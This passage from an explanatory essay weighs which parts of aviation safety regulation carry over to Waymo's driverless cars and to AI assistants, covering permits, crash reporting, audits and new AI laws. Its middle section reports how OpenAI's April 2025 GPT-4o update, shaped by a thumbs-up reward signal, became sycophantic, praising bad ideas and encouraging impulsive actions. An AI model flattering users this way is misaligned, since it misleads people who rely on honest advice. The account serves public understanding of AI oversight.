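California comes closer to aviation. A manufacturer may not deploy driverless cars until the DMV approves its application, and it must apply separately to change the operational parameters. This second approval covers where and how the cars may drive, not each software version. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that the DMV could act quickly in November because it could modify Waymo's permit.

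The state's new rules, adopted in April 2026, also require a structured safety case and at least 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. By the zero-failure calculation, 50,000 miles without a failure supports only a claim of at most one failure in about 17,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched the US rate of fatal crashes. The required test mileage is therefore useful for finding obvious faults, but most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

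Requiring approval for every update would delay safety fixes. If the DMV had needed three months to review the school-bus fix, cars with the known fault would have stayed on the road or the service would have stopped. A change plan approved in advance, like those for medical devices, would suit Waymo better. The plan could let Waymo release a fix at once if it passed tests for each situation, and require a review for anything that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The freeway cases suggest that the company should also have to meet a failure limit, agreed with the authority beforehand, before returning to a place where its cars have failed. In November the DMV asked for "effective corrective actions" without specifying how much evidence it required.

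### What road regulators find out

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* lists the crashes they must report within five days, including those in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Companies can report less serious crashes monthly.

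A car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger this duty. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A month later, after the school district had listed 19 violations, Topka asked Waymo whether it had a fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). NHTSA can demand records once it is investigating, but it first has to learn of the problem. Aviation's occurrence reporting covers many events in which nobody was hurt, and driverless cars need the same kind of reporting.

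California has begun to fill this gap. According to Inside Global Tech, police officers there have been able to issue a notice since July 2026 when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can also request information about risky behaviour, and manufacturers must report certain system failures. This information would be more useful if manufacturers also reported how often their cars encountered each situation, because regulators could then calculate rates of violations and failures.

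Aviation's practice of independent accident investigation already extends to AI systems on the road. The NTSB, which investigates aircraft accidents, also investigates road accidents. School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation in January into incidents involving Waymo vehicles and school buses.

The condition that users be trained fits least well. Passengers need no skill, but police officers, road workers and children leaving a bus all have to deal with the car, and most have no training for it. The recall over police-directed intersections followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something blocked the officer from view. A trial with a range of passengers would have missed this problem. For Waymo, the equivalent of testing with different pilots would be testing with officers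 who signal in different ways.

### Why assistants and agents are harder

A general-purpose assistant has no single intended function. The same model may write a cover letter, explain a blood test or help someone decide whether to leave a marriage. Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that nobody can properly assess the risk of such a model without a defined operational design domain. The adviser's engineers could divide landings into 12 situations and test each one, but nobody can write a similar list for conversation.

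Agents, which carry out tasks by using software, can also have consequences that a user may not notice in time. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight. The developer may have updated the model the night before, another company may have built the booking service, and the user may have connected the credit card. This arrangement lacks the airline industry's clear division between manufacturer and operator. Models whose weights anyone can download may have no identifiable operator.

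Investigators need the assistant's stored memories as well as its version number, as they do for the adviser that keeps notes on captains. These memories may include details of a user's health or family problems. Some users also try to make the assistant misbehave, which pilots do not normally do with their instruments, so failure rates from ordinary use can greatly understate the risk from deliberate misuse.

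Narrower products are easier to handle. A shop could build an agent on a general model and allow it only to grant refunds of up to $100, with a total of $5,000 a day. Ordinary software can enforce both limits, whatever the model proposes and however often the developer updates it, which is a form of run-time assurance. Engineers could also describe the product's domain, test it on past refund requests and train the staff who supervise it. The method does not help much with open-ended advice, because no simple rule can tell encouragement from harmful flattery.

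### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update for exactly that kind of flattery. GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The company gives a detailed account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honest or useful answers.)

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each, engineers trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

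Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the other signals give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the other signals have weight w, the totals are:

candid = (1 − w) × 1.0 + w × 0.5

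flattering = (1 − w) × 0.6 + w × 0.9

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one when w is above 0.5. If w starts at 0 and each of three changes adds 0.2, a test of any one change shows the candid answer ahead by 0.90 to 0.66. With all three changes, w is 0.6 and the flattering answer is ahead by 0.78 to 0.70.

OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the update's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

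The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. People soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising poor business ideas and supporting risky decisions. OpenAI says the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

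OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected the effect to be small.

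OpenAI successfully returned to an earlier version. It had kept a usable one and reinstalled it within days, far faster than most airlines could. The evidence it had before release was much weaker. A thumbs-up shows that the user was satisfied, but like an uneventful landing in the adviser's records, it doesn't establish whether the advice was good. A larger trial would only have made it more certain that people liked the new version.

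Suppose the old version went along with a user's bad plan in 5% of conversations and the new one in 15%. A suitable test would have needed only about 140 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The engineers knew about sycophancy in general, but it was not on the list of failures that could stop a release. Assistant developers can copy aviation's practice of assessing failures before designing the tests, even though their list will never be complete.

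### Proposals to copy aviation's institutions

Researchers have suggested copying aviation's institutions as well as its engineering. *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (Shneiderman, 2016) proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) cited aviation's accident databases as the precedent for a public collection of AI failures. The resulting AI Incident Database draws heavily on news coverage, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, a limitation it shares with voluntary pilot reports.

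Licensing is more controversial. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) discusses requiring a licence to develop or deploy the most capable models, and cites air travel as one of the industries that already use licences. This kind of licensing applies to companies and their products, and differs from examining an AI system as if it were a pilot.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also warn that it would concentrate the market in a few companies, so many products would share the same flaws. Waymo's closed-lane incidents are a small-scale example of the effects of a shared flaw. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) adds that regulators may lack the technical standards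 and expertise to make licensing or auditing work.

The enforcement objection is strong for models that people can download and run, but weaker for a service that one company hosts for hundreds of millions of people, because an authority can easily find that company and order it to restore an older version. For hosted services, the lack of standards is the more serious objection. The FAA can refuse a type certificate because it has detailed rules for what an aircraft must do, whereas a licensing office without such rules would judge paperwork or the applicant's reputation.

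A company usually chooses and pays its own outside auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to report favourably. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits are more technical than measuring pollution, but the incentive is the same. Aviation is a poor model for auditor independence, since the FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing's own employees.

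### Reporting duties and promised audits

Some of these proposals have become law. The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in 2027. The last column of the table applies each duty to the GPT-4o update, as if the duty had been in force in April 2025.

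| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Would it have covered the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if the model was part of a high-risk system and serious harm followed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Only if someone linked serious harm to it |
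| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Very unlikely |
| New York, RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours | Very unlikely |

When Article 73 matters in practice depends on the Act's other high-risk rules, which the European Commission has proposed to postpone. All four duties mainly cover severe harm, so a fault that gives millions of people slightly worse advice could fall outside them all, just as the federal crash rule does not cover a driverless car that passes a school bus. The laws could also require developers to report what happened and what their tests missed whenever they withdraw an update for safety or behaviour reasons. Developers know when they have withdrawn an update, so there would be little room for argument about whether the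 duty applied. This requirement might make a company hesitate to withdraw an update, so the report itself should not lead to a penalty.

The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is effective for a hosted service, but the Commission cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

In the United States, outside audits of the largest AI developers depend on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so auditors could start before they know what standard to apply. The Gujarat results suggest that the government should at least recheck a random sample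 of the audits. For systems that change every few weeks, an annual audit should also concentrate on how the company approves and withdraws updates, because the version the auditors examine may have been replaced before they publish.

### Which elements transfer

| Element of the aviation approach | Driverless cars | General-purpose assistants and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Transfers as it is; regulators can restrict roads and conditions | No counterpart for open-ended use; possible for narrow products |
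| Failure assessment before testing | Transfers as it is | Needs change: the list must stay open and grow after each incident |
| Testing with representative users | Needs change: include police, road workers and pedestrians | Needs change: cover vulnerable users and deliberate misuse |
| Approval of each version | Needs change: approve a plan, and review changes that go beyond it | Needs change: set release tests that can block an update |
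| Run-time monitor | Transfers for physical limits; harder for reading cones or hand signals | Needs change: limit an agent's spending and permissions; no simple monitor for advice |
| Return to an earlier version | Transfers, if the earlier version lacks the fault | Transfers for hosted services; no counterpart for downloaded models |
| User training and checks | No counterpart for passengers and the public | No counterpart for the general public; possible for staff at work |
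| Compulsory reporting | Needs change: add dangerous events without a crash, and count exposure | Needs change: add withdrawn updates and less severe harm |
| Independent investigation | Transfers as it is; the NTSB already covers roads | No counterpart to the NTSB; would need access to versions and memories |
| Authority to ground a fleet | Transfers through permits, but a state's order stops at its border | Needs change: works for hosted services in the EU, not for downloaded models |
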